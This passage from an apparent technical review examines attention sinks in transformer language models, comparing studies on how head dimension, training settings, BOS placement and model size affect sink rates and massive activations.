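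Training with BOS in every chunk also makes the model depend on it. Without BOS, the sink vanishes and the loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). The model trained with BOS before every document keeps a sink in half of its heads, and its loss barely rises. This is probably because many of its chunks began in the middle of a document, so it also learned to use an ordinary first token as a sink.

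BOS placement during training is at most part of the reason Mistral-7B-v0.3 loses its sink without BOS while the Llama 3 models keep theirs. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS, Mistral's loss fell slightly, whereas loss rose sharply in the models trained with BOS in every chunk.

Barbero and colleagues conclude that sinks seem to form inevitably during training, however the training data is packed. Their results support this only in that every model had some sink under its usual test conditions. The strength of the sinks varied too much for them to be a fixed property of the architecture.

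### Gradient sinks

Training produces such long vectors at the sink, which is puzzling because normalisation removes the length of a token's vector before each attention block. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. A gradient describes how the loss would change with a small change to a vector or weight, and the optimizer updates the weights using their gradients.

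A strong sink's value vector receives gradients from nearly all later tokens, each weighted by that token's attention to the sink. If each of a text's 2,048 tokens gives the first token 80% of its attention, the weights total about 1,640 for the first token and an average of 0.2 for each of the others. Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradients a gradient sink.

They compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31, measuring both at the normalised input to attention. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as large, both in their own models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters and in released models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because all of that token's attention goes to itself whatever its query is.

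The gradient must then pass back through RMSNorm to reach the residual stream. If $J(h)$ is the matrix of RMSNorm's derivatives at the vector $h$, the most it can multiply a gradient by is

$$\lVert J(h)\rVert \le \frac{w_{\max}}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest learned scale and $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates. RMSNorm keeps only a vector's direction, and a small nudge hardly turns a long vector. Making the vector 100 times as long therefore makes this upper limit 100 times smaller. Chen and colleagues found the pattern in their own models: the largest gradients occurred at the longest vectors, where RMSNorm also damped them most. As a result, the gradient in the residual stream changed little from one side of most attention blocks to the other.

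This shows that massive activations damp gradients, but it doesn't show that training produces them for that reason. Chen and colleagues tested the causal claim by damping the gradients in another way. If massive activations are a response to concentrated gradients, they should then shrink. The method, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

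where $C$ is a positive number learned for each head. Long value vectors pass almost unchanged. A vector whose squared length is $C/9$ shrinks to a tenth, and so does its gradient in every direction except along the vector itself, where 28% remains. Since sink tokens have short value vectors, V-scale mostly damps the gradient at the sink.

In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average of the other early tokens to about 6 times. The sinks stayed as strong, or became slightly stronger in some layers, while the first token's vector in the residual stream became much shorter. A model with 1 billion parameters gave the same result.

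V-scale also changes the values, which could have caused the effect. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 300-million-parameter model in which they changed only the gradients and left the values alone. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This is strong evidence that gradients help produce massive activations, because the model computes its outputs in the same way as the baseline and differs only in how it learned its weights.

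The idea that sinks concentrate gradients and massive activations grow in response doesn't explain every change in the activations' size. It implies that more sinks should usually mean larger activations, but in the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, training on twice as much text produced more sink heads and halved the largest activation. Gradients may also shrink or cancel more as training goes on, but neither group tested this. Chen and colleagues studied only Llama-like models without mixture-of-experts layers, and they don't rule out effects of the data, the optimizer or numerical precision.

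### The size of the initial weights

The scale of a model's random initial weights affects its sink after training. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two scales. For a weight matrix whose inputs have $d$ coordinates, the standard deviation of the initial weights is $1/\sqrt d$ in the usual setting and $1/d$ in the small one. When $d$ is 2,048, these are 0.022 and 0.0005.

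In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller scale raised average attention to the first token by about 11 percentage points. The loss improved by only 0.003, so the two models predicted text almost equally well. The other experiments measured sink rate instead of average attention, so their changes cannot be compared with this increase.

Hang and colleagues argue that the stronger sink hides part of the benefit of small initial weights, and that a constant in RMSNorm hides another part. When they added gated attention, the loss fell by 0.047 with small initial weights and by 0.004 with the usual ones. The gate adds about 150 million parameters, but both models received them, so they can't be the main reason for the larger drop. The gate may help in ways unrelated to the sink, so the experiment doesn't show that the sink was harmful.

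### Comparing released models of different sizes

These results make it hard to attribute a difference in sink rate between two released models to their size. Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 18% in their softmax baseline with 60 million parameters and 45% in their model with 1 billion. That 27-point difference is smaller than the 45-point change that training settings alone produced at 7 billion parameters.

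Training settings also tend to change with size. Hang and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for their smallest model (0.1 billion parameters) and 0.0002 for their largest (1.5 billion). In the 7-billion-parameter runs, lowering the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.00015 reduced the sink rate from 52% to 32%. Comparing models whose learning rates fall as size grows could therefore understate the effect of size. Using one learning rate for every model wouldn't solve the problem, because a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one.

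Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that they can't properly account for how the released models they study were trained. When they compare the three sizes of Llama 3.1, they assume the models had similar training, which is more reasonable within one family than across families but is still an assumption. A stronger test would train every size on the same text with the same use of BOS, tune the learning rate for each size and measure the sink at several points in training.

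## Attention sinks measured from small to very large models

Researchers have found attention sinks in released language models with 14 million to 405 billion parameters. In the Pythia and Llama 3.1 families, the larger models have more sink heads. In Llama 2, the sink rate hardly changes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The families differ in more than size, and the studies measure different things, so the figures can't be combined into a single curve.

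### Sink rates up to 13 billion parameters

Gu and colleagues cover the widest range of small models. They measured Meta's OPT and Llama models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and ten Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All measurements use texts of 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3. For most models the rate appears only in a graph, but they give exact figures for these:

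| Model | Parameters | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 77.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 97.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 8 billion | 99.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 91.7% |
| Jamba-v0.1 | 52 billion | 88.5% |
| Jamba-1.5 Mini | 52 billion | 87.9% |

Only 4 of Jamba's 32 layers use attention, and the rest are Mamba layers, so its sink rate describes a small part of the network. The model also uses just 12 billion of its parameters for each token.

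LLaMA2-13B has a slightly lower rate than LLaMA2-7B, but both are too close to the ceiling for the comparison to reveal much growth.

Gu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the effect of size. In the main text, they report that Pythia is the only family in which larger models tend to have more obvious sinks. In the appendix, they state that sinks grow with size within each family, along with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The exact figures for Llama 2 contradict the appendix.

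Across model families, stronger sinks don't mean higher accuracy. OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size but score about the same on HellaSwag. A family's design and training can therefore change the strength of its sinks without making it more capable.

### Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters

The best evidence for growth at large sizes comes from Barbero and colleagues, who compared three Llama 3.1 models. They used 170 of Gu and colleagues' texts, cut to 64 tokens, but raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8:

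| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Sink rate at 0.8 | Heads below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% | 553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% | 1,357 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% | 3,501 |

Most of the growth happens between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Increasing the parameter count almost sixfold from there adds only five percentage points.

The 46% for the smallest model is far below the 99% that Gu and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B, probably because of the higher threshold. The difference between Llama versions can't explain the gap, because Peng and colleagues measured 94% in Llama 3.1 8B itself. In a 64-token text where all other tokens score equally, the first token receives an average of 30% of the attention if its score leads by 2.2, but it needs a lead of about 4.8 to receive 80%. Roughly half of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter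 model appear to fall between these two levels, which means they have a sink by the usual definition but not a strong one.

The stricter threshold also avoids the ceiling that would have hidden most of the growth at 0.3.

The statement that about 80% of heads form strong sinks comes from the 78% at 405 billion parameters. The paper cites the same results for its claim that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to BOS, but those results give only the share of heads. If 78.3% of heads give BOS more than 80% of their attention, the average over all heads could be anywhere from 63% to 96%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 37% to 89%. An average of 80% in the largest model is plausible, but the sink rate doesn't establish it. Because the two ranges overlap, the rates alone also don't prove that average attention to BOS increased between the two models.

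Depth also complicates the comparison, because a fixed number of layers without strong sinks is a smaller share of a deeper model. If each model had 16 such layers, and 92% of the heads in all its other layers had a strong sink, the three rates would be 46%, 74% and 80%, almost exactly what Barbero and colleagues measured. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that we can't tell from the totals whether larger models have stronger sinks within layers or more layers with strong sinks. Heads with weaker sinks are most common in the middle layers. Between the smallest and the largest model, their number grows about sixfold, while the total number of heads grows almost sixteenfold.

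Barbero and colleagues read the trend as support for their theory that larger models need stronger sinks to limit how much information mixes between tokens. The measurements fit that prediction but would also fit other explanations, since the three models differ in more than one aspect of size.

### The dispute over a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

An earlier debate about extreme activations, in work on quantisation, also began with an apparent effect of size. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. A few very large activations make this difficult, because a scale wide enough to include them leaves little precision for the rest. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, reported a sharp change in these outliers near 6.7 billion parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, concluded that outliers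 depend on training conditions and don't follow from size alone.

Attention sinks occur in models hundreds of times smaller than those with 6.7 billion parameters, so they do not begin at that size. Gu and colleagues distinguish the outliers in that debate, which occupy the same coordinates in all tokens, from massive activations, which occur in only a few tokens. *From Attention to Activation* also treats them as separate problems that need different remedies. The debate is still a useful precedent, because a pattern across released models looked like an effect of scale until researchers examined how developers had trained them.

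### Secondary sinks

A model can also develop sinks beyond the first few tokens, which the usual sink rate doesn't count. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes secondary sinks, which are tokens that behave normally in the early layers and turn into sinks in later ones. The primary sink forms in an early layer and lasts through the network, whereas a secondary sink lasts between 2 and 22 layers and attracts less attention.

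The pattern appeared in long solutions to competition maths problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning. Tokens that will become secondary sinks have vectors of ordinary length until layer 22. That layer's feed-forward block then turns the vectors towards the BOS vector and makes them much longer. The longer the block's output vector, the more attention the token receives and the more layers the sink lasts for. Most of these tokens are digits, punctuation marks or line breaks.

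The preparation starts before layer 22. Wong and colleagues could often prevent a sink by replacing the future sink's vector in an earlier layer with the average vector of ordinary tokens. The replacement worked better in layers closer to layer 22.

To compare models, they gave the same 30 solutions to models from 11 families. They counted a token as a sink if the cosine between its vector and the BOS vector exceeded 0.95, and as a secondary sink if this happened in a later layer than for BOS. Nearly all the secondary sinks occurred in Alibaba's Qwen models and models built on them:

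| Family | 1.5 to 1.7 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0 | 7 | | |
| Qwen2-Math | 356 | 68,709 | | |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 32 | 87 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 2,777 | 95,854 | | |
| Qwen3 | 0 | 134 | 7,662 | 33,727 |

Blank cells mean Wong and colleagues did not test a model of that size. They found no secondary sinks in Llama 3.1 8B or in Code Llama at 7 and 13 billion parameters.

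Within Qwen3, the number of secondary sinks rises steeply with model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has none, and the one with 4 billion has 105. The number is almost the same at 8 billion, but 57 times as high at 14 billion. Secondary sinks also start earlier in the two larger models, mostly between layers 7 and 9, whereas in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters they all start in layer 16.

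Qwen2.5 shows no comparable jump. Its 32-billion-parameter model has slightly fewer secondary sinks than its 14-billion-parameter model on the 30 solutions, but about twice as many on a larger set of 500. The effect of size therefore varies even among models from one developer.

In the same table, training has a larger effect than size. Qwen2-7B has 7 secondary sinks, while Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained on large amounts of mathematics, has 68,709. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks arise to support reasoning, but they tested the models only on solutions to maths problems and did not measure whether removing the sinks makes a model worse at solving such problems.

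These counts also measure something different from a sink rate. The 33,727 secondary sinks in Qwen3-32B average more than 1,100 per solution. If all of them were active in one layer, a token at the end of the text would give each less than 0.1% of its attention on average. Many of these tokens have a vector like that of BOS but receive far less attention.

Wong and colleagues also noticed that attention to BOS is weakest in the middle layers, where secondary sinks appear, and propose that the secondary sinks compensate for the weaker BOS sink. Results from Llama 3.1 count against this as a general explanation, because Barbero and colleagues found weaker BOS sinks in its middle layers too, but its 8-billion-parameter model has no secondary sinks.

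Text length is the main practical problem in comparing models of different sizes. Some secondary sinks appear thousands of tokens into a solution, so a 64-token test can't detect them. A large Qwen model could therefore get an ordinary sink rate even though many other tokens act as sinks in long texts.

### Sinks as reference points

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, deny that sinks are an artefact of the architecture. They argue that a model compares tokens by the angles between their vectors and needs a fixed point from which to compare them. A sink provides this "reference frame". On this view, training finds sinks because they are useful, and the architecture influences the form they take.

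They distinguish three forms. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, a single token at the start serves as the reference. In Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-2, several tokens share this role, and in BERT-like models, the tokens at both ends serve as references. They attribute these differences to position encoding.

Their position is therefore closer to the architectural explanation than the word "artefact" suggests. They too trace sinks to the softmax. When they compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, every head that specialised in one token specialised in BOS. They concluded that architecture, not size, determines the type of reference frame. This result concerns which token becomes the sink, so it doesn't conflict with growth in the share of sink heads. Heads can all prefer the same token and still differ in how strongly they prefer it.

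Two earlier findings weaken the theory. A sink's value vector is so short that attending to it adds almost nothing that could orient another token's vector. The sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues also had almost no sinks and predicted text about as well as models with sinks, so language models don't need a sink as a reference point, at least up to 1 billion parameters.

With rotary encoding, position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. If a model numbered its positions from 100 instead of 0, the first token would be rotated and every score would stay the same. This is a problem for the explanation by Ruscio and colleagues, who argue that rotary encoding favours the first token because it alone is not rotated.

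They also predict that slower rotation lets more tokens act as sinks. Wong and colleagues consider their Qwen results consistent with this, but point out that Code Llama rotates slowly and has no secondary sinks. Qwen2-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are stronger counterexamples in their table, because they rotate faster than the general models of the same size and have thousands of times as many secondary sinks. Since the rotation also differs, the mathematical training may not be the only cause of the increase.

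On Pythia, the paper contains two results about size that are easy to confuse. One is a non-monotonic relation between size and the "spectral gap", the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues of an attention matrix. A larger gap means that one pattern dominates the matrix more clearly. Ruscio and colleagues measured how the gap changed over the first eight steps of training:

| Pythia model | Change in spectral gap |
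|---|---|
| 1.4B | −0.0002 |
| 2.8B | +0.0014 |
| 6.9B | +0.0031 |
| 12B | +0.0007 |

Eight training steps out of 143,000 can't support their inference that reference frames form most efficiently at certain model sizes. Sinks in Pythia 1B first appear after nearly 3,000 steps, so the models in the table almost certainly had no sinks yet.

The other result is for fully trained models. A score for how consistently heads attend to the token they attend to most rises from 31% at 2.8 billion parameters to 37% at 6.9 billion and 42% at 12 billion. Gu and colleagues also saw growth with size in Pythia, but they used a different measurement. The token in this result is "the" with a space before it, which rarely starts a text. The score is also based on very few heads, from one in the smallest of the three models to four in the largest.

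### What else changes with size

Even within a family, a larger model is rarely just a larger copy of a smaller one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, and Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describe how they built and trained the models:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Head dimension | Training tokens | Peak learning rate |
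|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 64 | 0.3 trillion | 0.001 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 64 | 0.3 trillion | 0.0003 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 256 | 0.3 trillion | 0.0003 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 128 | 0.3 trillion | 0.0002 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 80 | 0.3 trillion | 0.00016 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 0.3 trillion | 0.00012 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 128 | 0.3 trillion | 0.00012 |
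| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 2 trillion | 0.0003 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 40 | 128 | 2 trillion | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 128 | about 15 trillion | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 128 | about 15 trillion | 0.00015 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 128 | about 15 trillion | 0.00008 |

The table shows that all three Llama 3.1 models have a head dimension of 128 and trained on about the same amount of text, so neither factor can explain the growth. Depth, the number of heads and the length of the token vectors all increase together, so any of them could be responsible.

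The two Llama 2 models also have the same learning rate, which makes them the best-controlled pair in the table. But the larger model has less than twice as many parameters and only eight more layers. Because the size difference is so small and both sink rates are so close to the maximum, their similarity is weak evidence that size has no effect.

The larger Pythia and Llama 3.1 models were trained with lower learning rates than the smaller ones, so comparisons within both families may understate the effect of size. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model at a quarter of their usual learning rate, its sink rate was 6% instead of 18%, even though it trained for four times as many steps and reached a slightly lower loss (3.67 against 3.73).

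The amount of training text matters in comparisons between model families. LLaMA2-7B has a sink rate of 92%, while the 7-billion-parameter baseline that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained has 46%. Both have a Llama-style design, but LLaMA2-7B was trained on 20 times as much text. The two studies may not have used the same test texts, so part of the gap could come from the measurement. Even so, a trend line through small Pythia models and large Llama models would mix the effect of size with that of a fiftyfold difference in training data.

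Peng and colleagues found similar sink rates beyond the first two layers in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. This doesn't establish that size hardly matters, because Meta made the two smaller models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and training what remained. They may have inherited their sinks from the larger model, so we can't tell from them what models of their size would learn from scratch.

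Pythia can help separate some of these factors because its settings don't all increase together. Pythia 1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia 410M but eight fewer layers, and its head dimension is four times as large. Both models were trained with the same learning rate and amount of text. If depth drives the growth in sinks and head dimension has little effect, Pythia 410M should have the higher sink rate.

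## Which aspects of size strengthen the sink

In training runs that vary the attention heads and little else, head dimension has the largest effect on the sink. The number of heads matters less, and the effect of depth has not been tested. The best evidence comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who changed the heads of their 7-billion-parameter model but kept its 32 layers, the length of its token vectors and its training text the same.

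Their sink rate is slightly broader than the usual one. It counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average, whereas Gu and colleagues count only the first token.

### Head dimension and the number of heads

In one series, Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept 32 heads per layer and varied the head dimension, which also changes the size of the attention blocks. The model with a head dimension of 8 therefore has about 2 billion fewer parameters than the baseline. In a second series, they reduced the number of heads as the head dimension grew, which kept the product of the two at 4,096 and the parameter count the same.

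| Head dimension | Sink rate with 32 heads | Perplexity | Heads at fixed total width | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 512 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 256 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 128 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 64 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 (baseline) | 46.0% | 10.1 | 32 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | | | 16 | 52.1% | 10.1 |

Increasing the head dimension at fixed total width raises the sink rate from 11% to 52%, although depth and parameter count stay the same. Parameter count alone therefore can't determine how common sinks are. Most of the increase comes at small head dimensions. Going from 64 to 256 adds only eight points, and changing the learning rate can have a larger effect.

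The models with small heads also predict text less well, but this does not seem to explain their weak sinks. The same model trained with a very low learning rate had a worse perplexity, 11.8, yet its sink rate was 19%, more than four times the rate with 32 heads of dimension 8.

A third series kept the head dimension at 128 and varied the number of heads. The sink rate was 37.1% with 8 heads, 41.7% with 16 and 46.0% with 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that extra heads add little once each head is large enough. Their other results show that the number of heads matters more when heads are small. At a head dimension of 16, going from 32 to 256 heads raised the sink rate from 9.8% to 30.8%.

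These rates are percentages of heads, so a higher rate with fewer, larger heads doesn't mean more sink heads in total. A rate of 52% with 16 heads per layer is about 8 sink heads per layer, while a rate of 11% with 512 heads per layer is about 56.

Massive activations also grow with head dimension. With 32 heads, the largest activation rises from 291 at dimension 8 to 3,818 at dimension 128.

### Why a larger head has more room for a sink

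Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a geometric explanation. In a sink head, queries must lie close to the sink's nearly constant key but also distinguish between ordinary keys when one of them is relevant, and a small head has few dimensions in which to do both.

A simple calculation shows how much the dimension matters. Suppose that each coordinate of a query or key has a typical size of 1, so that both vectors have a length of $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. If the query and the sink's key form an angle $\theta$, their score is

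$$\frac{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,\cos\theta$$

A perfectly aligned key scores 2.8 in a head of dimension 8 and 11.3 in one of dimension 128. Unrelated keys typically score between −1 and 1 in both. In a 64-token text, the first token needs a lead of about 2.2 to receive 30% of the attention on average. The share of the query's squared length that must point along the sink's key is then

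$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{2.2^2}{d_{\text{head}}}$$

This is about 60% at dimension 8, 15% at dimension 32 and 4% at dimension 128. A query in the smallest head would lose most of its capacity to select other tokens, while one in the largest would lose almost none. The calculation doesn't set a strict limit, because training can lengthen queries and keys, which raises all scores.

Another experiment supports the idea that the sink's key itself needs few dimensions. In a variant of their test with a learned key in each head, Gu and colleagues fixed some of the key's 96 coordinates at zero. With only one usable coordinate, 32% of heads still used the key as a sink. The share stayed between 23% and 32% with up to 16 coordinates and rose to 69% with 64. One direction is therefore enough for a sink in many heads, as long as the queries and ordinary keys can use the other dimensions.

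The geometric explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed the separation of keys in released models but don't report measuring it in the models with smaller heads.

### Why another study found no effect of head design

Gu and colleagues conclude that the design of the heads doesn't affect whether a sink emerges. They split the same total width of 768 coordinates into fewer and fewer heads in their 10-layer model:

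| Heads per layer | Head dimension | Heads in the model | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (baseline) | 96 | 80 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 4 | 192 | 40 | 10.7% | 3.74 |
| 2 | 384 | 20 | 13.0% | 3.76 |
| 1 | 768 | 10 | 19.5% | 3.78 |

The smallest head dimension among the small models is 96, but in the 7-billion-parameter model most of the increase in sink rate occurs below 64. The small models therefore don't cover the range in which head dimension matters most. The two conclusions also concern different questions, whether a sink forms and how strong it is. A sink emerged in every small model, and even the 7-billion-parameter model with the smallest heads had a sink rate above zero, so head dimension can change the strength of the sink without determining whether one forms.

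The two models still differ at larger head dimensions. The sink rate fell from 18% to 11% in the small model as the head dimension increased from 96 to 192, but rose from 46% to 52% in the large one as it increased from 128 to 256. This difference may be chance, because the small models have so few heads. With one head per layer, each head accounts for 10 percentage points of the sink rate. Fewer heads also made the small model's predictions slightly worse and the large model's slightly better, so we can't assume that larger heads help at every size.

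If the 7-billion-parameter results carry over to Pythia, head dimension may explain part of the sink's growth with model size there. Pythia 1B should then have a somewhat higher sink rate than Pythia 410M, which has more layers but heads a quarter of the size. A theory based on depth predicts a higher rate for Pythia 410M.

### The over-mixing theory

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow down what they call over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the tokens' vectors too similar.

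The theory builds on two kinds of collapse. In rank collapse, the final vectors of all tokens approach their average as depth increases. In representational collapse, the text ends in a repeated token, and the vectors of the last two tokens become nearly equal as the text before them grows longer. Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse, because if every vector is within $\Delta/2$ of the average, any two are within $\Delta$ of each other.

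In a network made of attention alone, without a residual stream or nonlinear functions, the tokens' distance from their average shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers have both, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that full rank collapse occurs only in linear systems, so the practical question is how quickly the tokens mix.

They measure mixing by how much a small change in one token's first vector can alter another token's final vector. If $x_i^{(0)}$ is the vector of token $i$ before the first layer and $x_j^{(L)}$ is the vector of token $j$ after layer $L$, then

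$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1 i}, \qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{jk} = \sum_{h} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{jk} + \delta_{jk}$$

Here $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{jk}$ is the attention that token $j$ gives to token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The term $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same token and 0 otherwise, and it represents the residual stream. $C$ limits how much one layer can stretch a change. The sum covers every route by which a change can travel from token $i$ to token $j$. (The published theorem divides $\delta$ by the number of heads, but its proof leads to the version above. With one head, the two agree.)

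### A worked case with three tokens

Consider an example with three tokens, two layers with one head each, and $C$ set to 1. Without a sink, every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. With a sink, the second token gives 80% of its attention to the first and 20% to itself, and the third gives 80% to the first and 10% each to the second and itself.

A change in token 2 can reach token 3 by two routes. It can stay at token 2 in the first layer and move in the second, or move in the first layer and stay at token 3 in the second. The bound adds the two products:

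- Even attention: $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac32 + \tfrac43 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.94$
- Attention with a sink: $0.1 \times 1.2 + 1.1 \times 0.1 = 0.23$

The sink reduces the possible influence of token 2 on token 3 to about a quarter. The same calculation gives the influence of each token on token 3:

| Attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.28 | 0.94 | 1.78 | 4 |
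| 80% on the first token | 2.56 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 4 |
| 80% on the first token, whose value is zero | 0 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 1.44 |

The first two rows have the same total, so within the bound a sink only moves influence from other tokens to the first one. Moving influence this way isn't enough to keep tokens distinct. The table also shows each token's share of token 3's final vector in a simplified network where each layer adds the attention-weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Token 3's own share falls from 44% with even attention to 30% with the sink, because the first token dominates.

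In the last row, the first token contributes nothing, and token 3's own share rises to 84%. The protection therefore depends on the sink's short value vector. The bound doesn't include this dependence, but Barbero and colleagues note separately that the short value vector at BOS leaves only the residual stream to carry information forward.

### What the theory predicts about size

Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in models with more layers, more heads or longer training texts. If $C$ is 1, the influences on a token add up to $(H+1)^L$ for $H$ heads and $L$ layers, so the total grows with heads and layers. It doesn't grow with text length, since a longer text divides the same total among more tokens. The prediction about length therefore depends on a separate argument, taken from earlier work, that attention flattens as the number of candidate tokens increases because attention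 scores have a limited range.

The predictions also don't follow from the bound alone. The bound gives only an upper limit on influence, and it treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can also change what other tokens attend to. And it doesn't show that training would respond to a higher limit by forming stronger sinks.

The results on the number of heads are mixed. With the head dimension fixed, more heads slightly raised the sink rate, as the theory predicts. With the total width fixed, going from 16 to 512 heads lowered the sink rate from 52% to 11%. This second result doesn't clearly refute the theory, since smaller heads may each contribute less and so lower the constant $C$. But the theory doesn't include head dimension as a separate variable, even though it had the largest effect in the experiments.

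The theory's most important prediction is that deeper models have stronger sinks, but none of the three groups trained models that differed only in depth. The sink rate rises across the Llama 3.1 models, which fits the prediction, but those models differ in more than depth. The attention-only model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained has twice as many attention layers as the baseline and a much higher sink rate. However, replacing SwiGLU with GeLU raised the rate almost as much without adding any attention layers, so the extra mixing from those layers may not be the reason.

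A proper test would involve training models with different numbers of layers but the same width, number of heads and data, and reporting the sink's strength in each layer.

### The perturbation test in Gemma 7B

To test whether sinks limit mixing in a real model, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a short passage about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best" in one sentence, which kept the number of tokens the same. They then measured how much the vectors of all tokens changed from layer to layer, with and without BOS at the start.

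The change affected the other tokens much more when BOS was missing, probably because attention spreads more evenly without BOS, so the change can reach other tokens through more paths.

A second test used requests to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. With BOS, the token vectors at the final layer were further from their average than they were without it, and this difference grew with the length of the request. The distance from the average also increases if the vectors only grow in magnitude, so this result is weaker evidence that the tokens remain distinct.

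The perturbation test supports the claim that Gemma 7B's sink keeps small changes from spreading. But it covers only one change to one passage, and removing BOS may disrupt the model in other ways, as it did in the small models trained with BOS at the start of every chunk. If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, changes could spread further because the model no longer works properly without it.

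Mistral-7B-v0.3 would allow a cleaner test because, without BOS, it loses its sink but predicts short passages about as well as it does with BOS. If the effect of a changed word still spread much further in Mistral without the sink, general disruption would be a less likely explanation.

Even a clean result would show only that the sink is useful once it exists, not that it formed because it limits mixing. A head with nothing relevant to add needs a no-op even in a one-layer model, where repeated mixing can't occur, so less mixing could be a side effect. Models with gates have few sinks and predict text equally well, so if deep models need to limit mixing, a sink isn't the only way.

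### Training context length

Training context length also tests the over-mixing theory, although it isn't an aspect of model size. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters at different context lengths. Each model saw 5 billion tokens in total, with the same number of tokens per training step. At a context length of 128 tokens, almost no sink formed. Sinks were much more common at longer lengths, and they generally developed faster as the length increased, until the effect levelled off. All the models reached similar losses.

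When Gu and colleagues limited how far back each token could attend, a sink emerged only if this window was large enough. It formed at the first token of the whole text, not at the oldest token in each window. This fits the theory, since smaller windows reduce mixing, but a simpler explanation is that most tokens can't see the first token. With a window of 128 tokens in a 2,048-token chunk, about 94% of them can't, so making it a sink would help little in training.

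Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested context length in their 7-billion-parameter model by choosing which positions counted towards the training loss:

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
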